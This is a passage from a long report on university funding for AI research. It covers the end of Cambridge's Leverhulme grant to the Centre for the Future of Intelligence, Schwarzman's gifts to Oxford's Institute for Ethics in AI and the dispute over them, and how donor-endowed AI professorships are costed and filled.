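CFI's award was one of several in a competition for Leverhulme Research Centres. The University of Liverpool won £10 million for a center on the design of new materials at about the same time, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *£10M Awarded for Leverhulme Centre in New Materials* (2015). The Trust made further awards in 2021 and March 2025 and will open the next round in February 2027.

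The Trust offers up to £1 million a year for five to ten years, according to C2D3's *Restricted Call*, a summary for Cambridge researchers from the university's data science center. Each center must have a named director responsible for the organization and its intellectual direction. Applicants choose their own topic, but the Trust expects them to bring in the social sciences and humanities. A proposal framed mainly in terms of the physical or life sciences is unlikely to do well.

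Medical research is excluded because it already has many large funders. The exclusion covers studies of disease, illness and disability, as well as work meant to inform clinical practice or lead to medical applications. A center could therefore use the money to study how AI changes people's trust in experts, but not to build an AI system that diagnoses cancer.

The rules vary a little between rounds. In 2024 the Trust wanted bids "strongly led by the Arts, Humanities and Social Sciences", according to Bournemouth University. Research Professional News described the same round as having no thematic restrictions, but both accounts can be true because applicants from those disciplines could still choose any eligible topic. For 2027 the Trust has told universities that it does not intend to impose disciplinary restrictions, according to the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research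 Centres 2027*. That would make it easier for a computer science department to lead a bid on AI alignment, provided it found partners in other fields.

A university may lead only one application, so most ideas must win an internal competition before reaching the Trust. At the University of Bath, for example, teams must involve at least three of its four faculties and schools. A panel will shortlist three proposals and then choose one, according to the university's *Selection process for Leverhulme Centenary Centres* (2026). The process takes more than a year, from the first discussions in May 2026 to the Trust's deadline for outline proposals in June 2027.

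A funded center reports to the Trust every year and again when the grant ends. The Trust grades the reports but sets no numerical targets, because the research it funds is so varied. This supervision is lighter than the hiring conditions on Open Philanthropy's 2018 award to FHI.

It is less clear whether a center can get a second grant. The Trust's annual report mentions no renewal procedure. Grantable's *Leverhulme Trust*, a commercial guide to grants, lists continuation funding as ineligible under the Trust's ordinary project grants, but those are a separate scheme. Under the center scheme's own rules, a new center should not duplicate existing work on a comparable scale, including work at university research centers, so a bid to continue CFI might fail because CFI already exists. Cambridge could also make only one bid, so CFI's staff would have to persuade the university to choose theirs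 over any other department's.

Even a successful bid would leave a long gap for the university or other funders to fill. In the last round, outline proposals were due in June 2024 and the Trust made its decisions in March 2025. If the Trust keeps to that timetable, the winners of the next round will hear in about March 2028, some 17 months after the tenth anniversary of CFI's launch.

The Trust remains interested in the subject. One of the three new centers it chose in 2025 will study interactions between human life and AI. This may not help CFI, because the Trust now has another center to support on a closely related topic.

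### What the host pays

Winning £10 million from the Trust costs a university a good deal of money. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026) gives the clearest account of these costs. Glasgow wrote it in August for staff who want to bid in the 2027 round, and based its advice on previous rounds because the Trust had not yet published its guidance.

The largest cost is probably senior academics' time. Glasgow expects the grant to pay for replacement teaching only for people who lead the center or one of its research themes, and only up to a third of a full-time post over three years. A director will need far more time than that over ten years, and the university has to supply it. Other senior academics on the project get no replacement teaching, so their departments must contribute all the time they spend on it.

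A professor who spends half of each week directing a center for ten years does the equivalent of five years of full-time work. The grant would pay for about one of those years (a third of a post for three years), leaving the university to cover four. If a professor costs £120,000 a year to employ, those four years would cost the university £480,000.

Glasgow also suggests that the host provide about one doctoral studentship for every £1 million of funding, or ten for a full-sized center. Those ten would be worth another £900,000, at roughly £90,000 each for a British student's fees and living costs. The host might also waive fees for some international students, charge less for facilities and supply administrators' time. Glasgow tells applicants to expect similar demands on partner universities, and CFI's three partners may have faced them too.

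Before Glasgow will put a bid forward, the departments involved must confirm that they can make these contributions. They must later approve a budget with a "negative contribution" of at least 10 percent, meaning that the center will bring in less than it costs them. If Glasgow measures the 10 percent against the grant, the shortfall on £10 million is at least £1 million. The professor's time and the ten studentships in the example already come to about £1.4 million.

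Only some of this is extra spending. The department already pays the professor, so what it loses is the teaching and research they would otherwise have done. A fee waiver costs nothing if the student would not have come without it. The government's Research Charities Support Fund also contributes to the overheads of universities that hold grants from charities. Even so, a department in financial trouble has good reason to hesitate before supporting a bid.

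Cambridge does not appear to have published what it contributed to CFI, and Glasgow's 2026 figures are only a rough guide to an award made in 2015. But both of CFI's first leaders already held Cambridge professorships, Price in philosophy and Ghahramani in information engineering, so the university was paying them before the grant began and could keep paying them after it ended. The executive director and the postdocs did not have that security.

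### Preparing for the end of the grant

CFI had several years to find other money, and it began by adding project grants to the core grant. According to the University of Cambridge, the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded Global AI Narratives, a project on how different cultures understand AI. village.do, a database of companies, lists $2.2 million from the German foundation Stiftung Mercator in March 2022. The database is unreliable on CFI's finances, since it shows this as the only money the center has raised, omitting the £10 million from the Trust.

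Teaching offers steadier income than project grants. CFI now runs master's courses on the ethics of AI, including a one-year MPhil and a part-time course for people with jobs. Students pay fees every year, so the university has a reason to employ people who can teach the subject as long as enough students apply.

A grant of this size is hard to replace with fees, though. Cambridge does not publish how much of each student's fee reaches CFI. If the center kept £10,000 per student, it would need 100 students a year to bring in £1 million. Those students would also need lectures, supervision and marking, so staff paid from fees would have less time for research than postdocs on the Leverhulme grant, who could do it full-time.

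In November 2023 Cambridge brought CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA) together in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute was set up for teaching as well as research, according to CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023). Its first director was Stephen Cave, a philosopher who had been CFI's executive director. CFI had about three years of its Leverhulme grant left, and it was now part of a larger institution whose existence did not depend on that grant.

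Combining the centers probably has practical advantages too. The three centers can share administrators and offer a wider choice of courses, and the institute's heads can argue for posts and space on behalf of a few dozen academics instead of a handful. The institute listed 27 academic staff by May 2026. Cambridge may also have avoided the strain that FHI put on its host faculty by giving the centers their own institute, although there is no public evidence that it had FHI in mind.

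Cambridge then appointed six assistant professors in 2025, two at each center. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, all six would teach in the coming academic year. CFI gained Dorian Peters, who works on the ethical design of technology, and Lucius Caviola, who studies the psychology of moral decisions and the effects of AI on society. CSER gained Charlotte Hammer, a specialist in infectious disease, and Alexandru Marcoci, who studies how AI affects social and democratic institutions. CHIA gained Umang Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI, and the cognitive scientist Ariel Goldstein.

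These appointments are the best evidence that Cambridge intends to keep the centers, since a university seldom recruits six academics to teach on courses it expects to close. Some also bring in outside money. Hammer holds CSER's grant from the Academy of Medical Sciences, and Goldstein has one from the European Research Council. But only some of their research concerns AI, and still less concerns loss of control or other catastrophic risks from AI. A center that depends on teaching will tend to hire in subjects that students want to study, which may not be the ones the original grant was meant to support.

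The university is also appealing to donors separately for the institute, CSER and CFI. CFI is seeking "partnerships with philanthropic donors and companies", according to the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. None of the appeals sets a target or mentions an endowment. The CFI appeal names Imperial and Berkeley as partners but no longer names Oxford, where FHI closed in 2024.

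These preparations were somewhat urgent because a university doesn't have to keep a Leverhulme center after the grant ends. The University of Dundee, which had a £30 million budget shortfall, told staff that it would shut its Leverhulme center for forensic science, according to Scottish Legal News' *Dundee University to close cutting-edge forensic science research centre*.

### CFI since autumn 2026

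The ten-year grant would end in October 2026 if counted from CFI's launch, but its exact end date does not seem to be public. Neither Cambridge nor the Trust has said publicly whether the grant was extended.

The Trust could have extended CFI's funding either by awarding new money or by letting Cambridge spend leftover money after the original end date. The Trust's accounts show no awards to research centers in 2023 or 2024, and it describes all three of its 2025 awards as new centers, so any further grant to CFI would probably date from later in 2025 or from 2026. Research funders often agree to let leftover money be spent late, particularly when hiring has taken longer than planned. Such an extension might never appear in the Trust's accounts, because it would involve no new award. CFI could have had money left over, since most of its researchers were not due to start until about six months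 after the launch.

The University of Cambridge's *Currently Active Grants in AHSS*, which covers the arts, humanities and social sciences, offers a little more evidence that the core grant has ended. In November 2026 it listed many Leverhulme fellowships and project grants but no Leverhulme center grant, and it listed grants held at CSER and CHIA but none under CFI's name. However, the university calls the list a sample and asks researchers to report anything missing, and grants held by CFI staff may appear under other departments.

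As far as the public record shows, CFI is still open. In May 2026 it had both an academic director, Cave, and an executive director, Rachel Adams, and the university was still asking for donations to it in September. Its income now probably comes from some mix of student fees, project grants, gifts and the university's general budget, but Cambridge has not published the proportions. The source of the executive director's salary is especially unclear, because few project grants would cover it and an executive director brings in no fees directly.

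It is also unclear whether the six assistant professors hold established posts. In its announcement, the institute did not say how long their contracts last or who pays for them. Caviola's title, "University Assistant Professor", suggests an established post, since it is Cambridge's new name for a university lecturer, a job that usually continues until retirement if the holder passes probation. Several of his colleagues at CFI are "Assistant Research Professors", a title more often used for fixed-term, grant-funded contracts. But universities also appoint lecturers for fixed terms, and a donor or a temporary university fund could be paying for the first few years of any of these posts.

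If these are established posts, Cambridge has turned part of a ten-year grant into lasting jobs without an endowment, and the university would bear the cost if student numbers fell. If they are fixed-term, CFI has gained a few more years and will have to look for money again.

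## The Schwarzman gifts and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, 2018 to 2026

Stephen Schwarzman, chairman and co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone, has given Oxford £185 million toward a humanities building that houses its Institute for Ethics in AI. The gift is more than eighteen times what the Leverhulme Trust awarded Cambridge for CFI. Oxford announced the building and the institute together, but does not appear to have said how much of the money was for the institute or whether any of it is a permanent endowment. Schwarzman had already given a larger sum to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which published more about its plans for the money.

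### MIT's college of computing

In October 2018 MIT announced the Stephen A. Schwarzman College of Computing, which it expected to cost about $1 billion. Schwarzman gave $350 million, and MIT had raised another $300 million from other sources. According to MIT News' *FAQ on the newly established MIT Stephen A. Schwarzman College of Computing*, the $1 billion would pay for a building, computing resources and an endowment to support 50 new faculty positions. Half of the new professors would work only in the college, and half would hold joint posts with other departments.

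MIT did not say how large the endowment would be or which parts of the plan Schwarzman's own gift would pay for. If a professor costs $250,000 a year and MIT spends 5 percent of the endowment annually, each post needs $5 million and all fifty need $250 million. MIT wanted to raise the endowment from donors so that the college would not take resources from the rest of the university.

Little of the money was for AI safety. The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing covers the whole field, and MIT expected it to absorb the existing department of electrical engineering and computer science. *MIT reshapes itself to shape the future* (MIT News, 2018) describes more modest plans for ethics: new courses, public forums, graduate fellowships, and small grants to help faculty start research. The college moved into its building in 2023, about a year later than planned.

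### What Oxford received

In June 2019, Oxford announced a £150 million gift from Schwarzman. The University of Oxford's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities* describes a planned building that would bring together seven faculties, from English to theology, and house the Institute for Ethics in AI. It would also have a library, a 500-seat concert hall and a 250-seat auditorium. It was a naming gift, and the building is called the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities.

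Schwarzman later added £35 million. The University of Oxford's *Groundbreaking ceremony marks start of Schwarzman Centre construction* (2023) announced £10 million of this and put his total at £185 million, so he must have promised the other £25 million after June 2019. The building opened in October 2025.

Some journalists treated the original gift as money for AI ethics alone. ITPro's headline was *Oxford University accepts £150m for AI ethics research*, and the Evening Times reported that the £150 million was for a new institute on the ethics of AI. Times Higher Education's headline, *Oxford receives £150 million gift to study humanities and AI* (2019), was more accurate but omitted the building.

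How Schwarzman's money was divided between the building and academic posts is not public. In its 2019 announcement, Oxford said the investment would let it "grow its academic posts and scholarships". But it also said the gift would launch a campaign for further donations to the building and its programs, so other donors may have paid for some of those posts. Oxford's later fundraising brochure, *The Stephen A Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities*, describes the building and the institute but gives no sum for either. When the building opened, Oxford described the £185 million as Schwarzman's total support "towards the project".

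The building could have used up the whole £185 million. According to the encyclopedia article *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities*, the Observer reported that the building's full cost was undisclosed. The article gives the floor area as 25,300 square meters. Spread over that area, £185 million comes to about £7,300 per square meter, a plausible cost for a building with a concert hall, a theater and a large library.

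Oxford could also have endowed the institute's main posts and still had most of the gift left for the building. Suppose a director and two associate professors together cost £350,000 a year. At a spending rate of 4 percent, a permanent endowment of £8.75 million, less than 5 percent of what Schwarzman gave, would cover their salaries. Oxford might have created such an endowment, spent part of the gift on salaries over several years, or paid the salaries from its general budget. Nothing it has published rules out any of these.

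### The institute's posts

The Institute for Ethics in AI belongs to the Faculty of Philosophy, which also hosted FHI. In December 2019 the university advertised for a director, who would report to the chair of the faculty's board. *Ethics in AI Institute Director*, the advertisement posted on a philosophy jobs website, lists the post as "tenured, continuing or permanent". Candidates needed a record of winning research income and had to be willing to help with the institute's fundraising, so Oxford evidently did not expect Schwarzman's gift to cover everything.

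The legal philosopher John Tasioulas got the job and started in October 2020. The rest of the first team was two associate professors (Carissa Véliz and Milo Phillips-Brown), two postdocs and two doctoral students, according to the University of Oxford's *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University’s Institute for Ethics in AI*. One of the postdocs, Carina Prunkl, came from FHI.

Véliz also became a tutorial fellow at Hertford College, and Phillips-Brown at Jesus College. A tutorial fellow teaches the college's undergraduates in small groups and helps to govern the college, which normally pays part of the salary. Both the faculty and the college have a reason to keep such a post, because the undergraduates would still need a philosophy tutor if Oxford closed the institute. FHI had few such ties to faculty and college teaching.

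The posts may also outlast the people in them. Phillips-Brown was not on the institute's staff list in August 2026, but the list did include Raphaël Millière, an associate professor of theoretical philosophy associated with Jesus College, who studies what AI systems can and cannot understand. If Millière holds the same post, the university and the college chose to fill it again with someone who works on AI, though they could have chosen a specialist in another part of philosophy.

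The institute opened to the public in February 2021 with AI and democratic culture as its topic. By February 2023 it had more than ten researchers, who were teaching undergraduates a course on AI ethics. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Institute team* lists three senior managers, six professors and lecturers, six postdocs, a research assistant and eight graduate scholars as of August 2026. The institute shares some academics with other departments. Ignacio Cofone's post is partly in the Faculty of Law, for example, and Ekaterina Hertog's is partly in the Oxford Internet Institute.

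It also had nine people working on management, events, communications and administration, including staff for its fellowship program and the Human-Centered AI Lab. That is a lot of support for a group of this size, and it may spare the faculty the kind of administrative work that FHI created for it. Oxford has not said who pays for these staff.

Most of the early-career researchers have less secure jobs than the associate professors. Postdocs at Oxford normally have fixed-term contracts, and theirs will end unless the institute finds money to extend them. Even if the postdocs left, the institute could keep a core of permanent staff.

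The Institute for Ethics in AI has an Advisory Council of people from industry, charities, public policy and universities, which meets twice a year. According to the institute's *Members of the Advisory Council*, the council's job is to "advise, guide and inform" the institute. It does not employ the director or act as an intermediary between the director and the faculty.

### New leadership and new money

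Tasioulas was still director in May 2024. The university later appointed Edward Harcourt, an Oxford philosopher and fellow of Keble College, as interim director for 12 months, according to the institute's *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director*. By August 2026 the institute's staff list gave his title as "Director", without "interim". Oxford does not appear to have said whether he will stay or it will advertise the post again.

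A continuing post therefore did not guarantee the institute a long-serving director, but a university can cover a gap more easily when it already employs suitable professors. CSER, by contrast, needed a grant from the Future of Life Institute before it could recruit a director.

The largest known addition to the institute's work is the Accelerator Fellowship Programme, which brings in academics, policymakers, technologists and artists to work on AI ethics. Oxford launched it in March 2025 as a five-year program with money from the Stephen A. Schwarzman Foundation (University of Oxford, 2025). Oxford does not seem to have published the amount. The money might be a spend-down gift or a grant paid in installments, since permanent endowments do not usually fund five-year programs.

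It is also unclear whether this money is part of the £185 million. Oxford gave that figure as Schwarzman's total in February 2023 and again in autumn 2025, several months after the program's launch, so either the university counts the foundation's support separately or it is using money Schwarzman had already promised.

The University of Oxford's original job advertisement, *Director of Research*, from May 2024, described the post leading the program as fixed-term. Caroline Green now holds that title and is one of the institute's three senior managers. If the program ends on schedule in about 2030, the institute will have to find other money for her post and the program administrator's, or lose both posts.

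In October 2026 the Accelerator Fellowship Programme listed 15 fellows, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, and Joy Buolamwini, who is known for her work on bias in AI. The institute's own visiting fellowship is much less generous. It offers nine weeks in Oxford with no stipend, according to University of Oxford's *Visiting Fellowship in Ethics of AI (2026/27)* (2025).

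Other money comes in smaller amounts. One of the postdocs works on a project about children and AI that the government's research funding agency supports, and a doctoral scholarship is named after the investment manager Baillie Gifford. Mapping the Arts and Humanities, a national register of humanities research, lists the Cosmos Institute and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI among the partners, but partners do not necessarily give money.

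### The dispute over the gift

In September 2019, soon after the gift was announced, academics, students, local councillors and activists published an open letter opposing it. The letter had 42 signatories at first and later more than 100. Yale Daily News counted 94 at one point, including 23 faculty members, 29 students and 19 alumni.

The letter's main objection was to how Schwarzman had made his money. According to Cherwell's *Billionaire’s Oxford donation sparks protest*, the signatories wrote that the center would be "built with the proceeds of the exploitation and disenfranchisement of vulnerable people". They had three main complaints about Blackstone and its chairman:

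- **Housing.** Blackstone is one of the world's largest landlords. Leilani Farha, then the United Nations special rapporteur on housing, had written to Schwarzman that the company's practices were gravely harming people's right to a home. Blackstone replied that her letter contained significant factual errors, and it pointed to the rental homes it had built and renovated.
- **The Amazon.** The news site The Intercept had linked Hidrovias, a Brazilian company in which Blackstone had invested, to a highway that has contributed to deforestation. Blackstone said that Hidrovias did not own or control the road.
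- **Politics.** Schwarzman had advised and supported President Trump. Here some critics went too far, and Cherwell corrected one of its articles to make clear that Schwarzman had not spoken in favor of Trump's travel ban or of leaving the Paris climate agreement.

The critics also disliked how Oxford had made the decision. The fullest account is *Too Close for Comfort* (2019) by Ben Jacob, a student journalist who belonged to a group that signed the letter. It reports that the university negotiated with Schwarzman for three years under a non-disclosure agreement. Oxford announced the gift three days before the end of the academic year, while many students were sitting exams, and held its first open meetings in July, when most of them had gone home. Faculty members had no say beforehand on whether the gift might damage the university's reputation.

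Oxford made the first approach to Schwarzman. Louise Richardson, then the vice-chancellor, took him a proposal for a humanities center in 2017, according to a Guardian report cited by Yale Daily News. That date is slightly hard to reconcile with three years of negotiations, unless the talks began before she made the proposal.

The university gave its most detailed reply in Cherwell's *‘Oxford Against Schwarzman’ anticipates billionaire’s arrival with new call to action*. A spokesperson said that staff had discussed a humanities building for more than a decade but had no money for one until Schwarzman's gift. The spokesperson added that the university had to keep the donation confidential until its governing council had approved it and the parties had signed. Its donations committee had approved Schwarzman as a donor after considering the ethical, legal, financial and reputational issues,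 according to the university.

Oxford set up that committee after a scandal in 2002, when a fellow of Pembroke College told an undercover reporter that a donation could secure a place for his son. The committee's findings on Schwarzman are secret. Jacob and others asked to see them, and the Oxford branch of the University and College Union, which represents academic staff, wanted a full account of the review and the names of the committee's members. Oxford refused to release the papers, arguing that disclosure could damage its relationship with the donor and deter other donors, and would put it at a disadvantage in competing for gifts.

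A tribunal has since rejected a similar argument in a case about another college. According to Solicitors Journal's *Harrison v Information Commissioner*, the judge saw no clear link between publishing two donation agreements and harm to the college's commercial interests, since the college had already named the donor and disclosed the amounts. This weakens Oxford's case but doesn't settle it, because a donor might not mind people reading a contract he signed but object strongly to them reading a committee's private assessment of his character and business.

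More broadly, Richardson argued that Oxford needed the money. She told the BBC that the gift would help hundreds of academics and thousands of students, and asked, "do you really think we should turn down the biggest gift in modern times?" Cherwell also reported her saying that Oxford was wealthy by British standards but not by American ones. At the time, Harvard's endowment was about £32 billion and Oxford's central endowment was about £3 billion, yet the two compete for the same staff and students. Oxford's humanities faculties also stood to lose European research grants because of Brexit.

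A building meets only part of this real need. The campaigners said that Oxford needed "investment in people not buildings", and they asked the university to guarantee that nobody would lose a job because of the new center. Their objection was reasonable, because better offices and a concert hall do not replace a lost research grant. But Schwarzman may not have been willing to give £150 million for lecturers' salaries, in which case Oxford had to accept the building or go without the gift.

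Common Ground, the group Jacob belonged to, wanted Oxford to reject the gift outright, but Oxford kept it. Other critics asked for an elected body of staff, students, alumni and local people to review future donations.

### Evidence of influence on research

Almost everything in the open letter concerned Schwarzman's business and politics, which don't show whether he interfered with research. Nobody appears to have reported publicly that he or Blackstone chose one of the institute's researchers, altered a paper or stopped a project. The letter accused Oxford of "already cleaving to Schwarzman's preferences", but this was a criticism of the university's spending priorities, made before the institute had a director.

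Schwarzman's interests may still have affected which subjects Oxford invested in. The university had wanted a humanities building for years, but the AI institute came with his gift, eight months after he had funded a college of computing at MIT. The public record does not show whether he or Oxford suggested the institute. Oxford gained permanent posts in the philosophy of AI, but its humanities faculties might have put new posts into medieval history instead if the choice had been theirs.

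He has also cared a great deal about naming rights. Jacob reports that Schwarzman once abandoned a planned $125 million donation to Yale because the university would not name a building after a living donor. Yale later named a student center after him in return for $150 million, which gave him influence over the name of a building but not over the university's research.

Oxford says its policies do not allow gifts to affect "academic freedom or content". The institute's publicly known structure supports this, because the director answers to the Faculty of Philosophy and has no published duty to consult Schwarzman. But the gift agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check what rights he kept. In 2019 the staff union asked Oxford to explain how it would govern the institute, according to Cherwell's *UCU calls for donation transparency*.

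The foundation's newer support, a five-year program, may create more pressure than the building did, because the people who run the program will probably hope that the foundation renews it. Oxford would keep the Schwarzman Centre even if someone there published a paper critical of private equity. Blackstone's spokesman told Yale Daily News in 2019 that the way a university community receives a gift inevitably affects the donor's appetite to give. There is no sign that anyone at the institute has held back because of this, but self-censorship is hard to detect from outside.

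### What the institute studies

According to *About the Institute*, the themes of the Institute for Ethics in AI range from AI's philosophical foundations to family life, health and care, governance and human rights. Véliz writes about privacy. Other researchers work on criminal justice, trustworthy AI, and who is responsible when people and AI agents act together. In March 2025 the institute held a meeting in Oxford for 150 participants on using generative AI in social care, which led to a white paper. Yuval Shany, an Accelerator fellow, has written about the United Nations Human Rights Council's first resolution on AI and human rights, adopted in October 2026.

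Tasioulas wanted AI ethics to be more philosophical than medical ethics had become. In a 2022 interview with the American Philosophical Association's blog, he warned that medical ethics tends to become "intellectually thin" and turn into committee work. He thought AI was helping philosophy by drawing attention to questions philosophers had neglected.

After FHI closed in 2024, one of its admirers complained online that the Institute for Ethics in AI was no substitute. This person wrote that the two seemed to overlap in subject, but that the Institute for Ethics in AI did not do the same kind of research or do it as well, and that none of its ideas or papers had changed the writer's thinking. This is the opinion of one reader, from the audience FHI had written for over 19 years. The Institute for Ethics in AI had been a working group for less than four years, and Oxford had founded it while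 FHI was still open, so it was never designed as a replacement.

The complaint is right about the difference in subject, however. In August 2026, none of the research staff's profiles listed human extinction, loss of control over AI or technical alignment as a main interest. Emma Curran, a lecturer who works on the distribution of risk and on what we owe to people in the far future, probably came closest. A donor who expected the institute to continue FHI's program would be disappointed, unless the gift agreement required it.

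The institute still has some contact with AI safety. Prunkl, the postdoc who came from FHI, became a lead writer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report and works on human oversight of general-purpose AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the best-known researchers on how to keep AI under human control, is now a senior fellow at the institute, though his fellowship is part of the five-year Accelerator program rather than a continuing university post.

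## Donor-funded professorships in AI, 2018 to 2026

Donors who want a university to study AI often pay for a professorship instead of a center. A professorship costs a few million pounds or dollars, usually carries a name the donor has chosen, and can in principle last as long as the university. Universities have announced many of these posts since 2018. Most are for AI in general, and several went to professors already at the university.

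### How a university endows a chair

The university first works out how large an endowment the post needs. Oxford's fundraisers multiply the yearly cost of the post, including pension contributions and payroll taxes, by 25, so that an annual income of 4 percent of the endowment will cover it. A professor who costs £120,000 a year therefore needs an endowment of £3 million. The formula comes from the University of Oxford's *Oxford Endowment Challenge Fund* (2019), the guidance for a scheme that adds university money to donors' gifts.

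The price of endowing a university post varies with its seniority and the date. Until September 2015, the University of Oxford asked for £2 million to endow an existing teaching post, a sum that would yield £80,000 a year at 4 percent. A full professorship in the history of sexualities later cost £4.9 million, according to Cherwell's *Mansfield College creates Oxford’s first LGBTQ+ History professorship*. The University of Cambridge planned its chair in crop science, which dates from 2016, around a bequest and a donation totaling £2.95 million.

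Some American universities charge far less for an endowed professorship. The University of La Verne (2022), in California, created one in AI with a $1 million gift. Michigan State University created one in responsible AI in 2018 with a gift of the same size. At a spending rate of 5 percent, $1 million yields $50,000 a year, a fifth of a $250,000 salary. The university has to find the rest, or use the income to supplement the pay and research budget of someone already on its staff.

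Before Oxford's fundraisers ask for a gift, they submit the donor's name to the committee that reviewed Schwarzman. The committee must approve anyone giving more than £100,000. The university and donor then sign a gift agreement covering the purpose of the post, its name and the payment schedule. For matched gifts, donors can pay in installments over up to five years, but Oxford prefers a single payment because money that arrives late may leave the endowment too small to pay for the post.

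The agreement also settles whether the university may spend the capital. Oxford has a "strong preference" for expendable endowments, whose capital it can spend in full, but only on the purposes of the gift. Under the matching scheme, it accepts a permanent endowment only if the donor will not give on other terms. The university's own contribution is always expendable. Oxford was still setting up funds for posts as expendable endowments in July 2026, according to its official journal, the University of Oxford Gazette (2026). It may therefore describe a chair as funded "in perpetuity" without a permanent endowment.

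Matching money makes a chair cheaper for the donor. In 2015 Oxford set aside £110 million from its publishing business, Oxford University Press, to add £1 to every £2 that donors gave. A donor could then endow the £3 million chair for £2 million. But the scheme exists to improve the university's finances, and the rules are strict about what the gift can achieve:

- The post must normally have been filled for four of the previous five years.
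- The income must replace money the university was already spending on it.
- The department cannot use the savings to hire anyone else or start new work.

In the £3 million example, Oxford no longer pays the professor's £120,000 from its general budget, but it gives up the £40,000 a year that its own £1 million could have earned. This leaves it £80,000 a year better off, with the same number of professors. The gift still gives the subject some protection, because a department short of money can save a salary by leaving an ordinary post empty, whereas the income from this fund can pay only for the post or for temporary cover. Oxford may match a gift for a new post in exceptional cases, if it would have wanted the post anyway.

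The scheme also favors broad subjects. Oxford will match a gift only if it expects to still want the same work in about ten years, or if the agreement lets it move the money to the next closest priority. "Foundations of AI" passes that test more easily than the alignment of large language models. Even a broad title can go out of date. In October 2024 Oxford renamed its Professorship of Informatics the Professorship of Computer Science, according to the University of Oxford Gazette (2024).

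A committee then chooses the professor. At Cambridge, this is a board of electors, which usually includes experts from outside the university. Cambridge University Reporter's *Electors to the Russell R. Geiger Professorship of Crop Science* (2025) lists members from Oxford and a research laboratory in Norwich alongside Cambridge academics.

Donors sometimes have a say in how the chairs they fund are filled and run. Ten electors choose Oxford's Cancer Research UK Professor of Medical Oncology, and the university appoints one of the ten in agreement with the charity that endowed the chair. The charity must also agree to the choice of department and to changes in the fund's rules. By contrast, the published terms of Oxford's McCord Professorship of Philosophy and AI give the donor no such rights.

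An endowed chair can pass to a successor, but some chairs end with their first holder. Cambridge University Reporter's *Establishment of a Professorship of Data-intensive Mathematical Physics* (2025) announced a chair "for a single tenure" from January 2026. Cambridge has often made such chairs permanent later but is not required to.

### New jobs and new titles

A gift adds a researcher only if the university hires someone it would not otherwise have employed. Georgetown University plans to make such a hire with $13.7 million from Robert Bertrand, a retired businessman, and his wife, Allison. The university was searching for a professor in September 2025 and hoped to have one in place by fall 2026 (Barone, 2025, *$13.7M gift establishes endowed Computer Science chair focused on artificial intelligence*). If Georgetown endows the whole sum and spends 5 percent a year, the Bertrand Chair will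 have $685,000 annually, enough for a senior professor and a small research group.

The University of Toronto is also recruiting from outside. In December 2025 it announced the Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence, named after Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Google gave 10 million Canadian dollars, which the university matched. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence*, the money is divided between an endowment and research funding, but the university did not publish the amounts. Hemmadi (2025), in *Google gives University of Toronto $10M for new AI role*, describes the C$20 million as the budget for a scientific group that the new professor will lead. Toronto's matching money therefore increases the funding for the post, whereas Oxford's mostly relieves the university of a cost.

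Google's AI company, DeepMind, had earlier paid for chairs in Britain. Cambridge recruited Neil Lawrence from Amazon as its first DeepMind Professor, according to the university's *Cambridge appoints first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning*. DeepMind also agreed to support two postdocs and a doctoral student at University College London, Research Professional News reported.

The University of Washington, in Seattle, received $10 million from Charles Simonyi, a software developer at Microsoft, and his wife, Lisa. It announced that Noah Smith, who was already its Amazon Professor of Machine Learning, would become the first Simonyi Chair, subject to approval by the university's regents. Smith was also to become vice provost for AI, and his first task was to run grants for faculty who want to use AI in their teaching. The gift must also pay for student scholarships, computing equipment and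 a committee on AI governance, so the chair's endowment must be smaller than $10 million, though the university has not said by how much.

Oxford's Ashall Professorship of the Foundations of AI went to Michael Wooldridge, who already led AI research in the computer science department. The University of Oxford's *Oxford establishes Ashall Professorship in Artificial Intelligence following Ashall donation* says that the Endowment Challenge Fund matched the gift from Michael and Hilary Ashall, but does not give the amount. If the fund's 2019 rules still applied, the money probably replaced salary that Oxford was already paying. But those rules allowed exceptions for new posts, and the chair may have been one, since Wooldridge called it "a unique academic position".

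The McCord Professorship works in a similar way, and its terms are public. The Cosmos Institute, an American nonprofit, funded it with an expendable endowment. The endowment pays for the professor's salary, expenses and overheads, but if other sources cover these, Oxford can spend both the income and the capital on the professor's research. The first holder, Philipp Koralus, was already an Oxford professor of philosophy and cognitive science, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Philipp Koralus*. He directs the Human-Centered AI Lab, which Oxford announced soon after closing FHI. Oxford has not published how much the Cosmos Institute gave or how much of his salary the endowment covers.

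Giving an existing professor a new title can still lead to a new job. Koralus left another named professorship when he moved to the McCord chair. If Oxford refilled that post, the philosophy faculty gained a person, but the new hire may work on something other than AI.

It is also hard to tell whether a chair makes its holder more productive, because universities tend to give chairs to people who have already done well. Wooldridge had published more than 450 scientific articles when he received his. If he publishes more than other professors over the next ten years, the chair may have contributed little. A fair test would compare chair holders with colleagues who had similar records but no chair. It would also have to separate the effect of the title from that of the research money, which might have been just as useful without the title.

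### Which chairs name safety or ethics

None of the chairs in this table names AI safety or alignment as its field.

| Chair | Announced funding | Field | First or current holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omura-Saxena, Michigan State | $1 million | Responsible AI | Not named in the announcement |
| Baillie Gifford, Edinburgh | Part of a £5 million pledge | Ethics of data and AI | Recruited from the US |
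| Schwarz (two posts), Oxford | Not published | AI, government and policy; AI and work | New posts |
| Ashall, Oxford | Not published | Foundations of AI | Existing professor |
| McCord, Oxford | Not published | Philosophy, cognitive science and AI | Existing professor |
| Simonyi, Washington | Part of $10 million | AI and emerging technologies | Existing professor |
| Bertrand, Georgetown | $13.7 million | Computer science, with a focus on AI | To be recruited |
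| Hinton, Toronto | C$20 million | AI | To be recruited |
| Schwartz Reisman, Toronto | Not published | Technology and society | Existing professors |
| Rees Feinberg, Cambridge | "Multi-million-dollar" | Global risk | Not named in the announcement |

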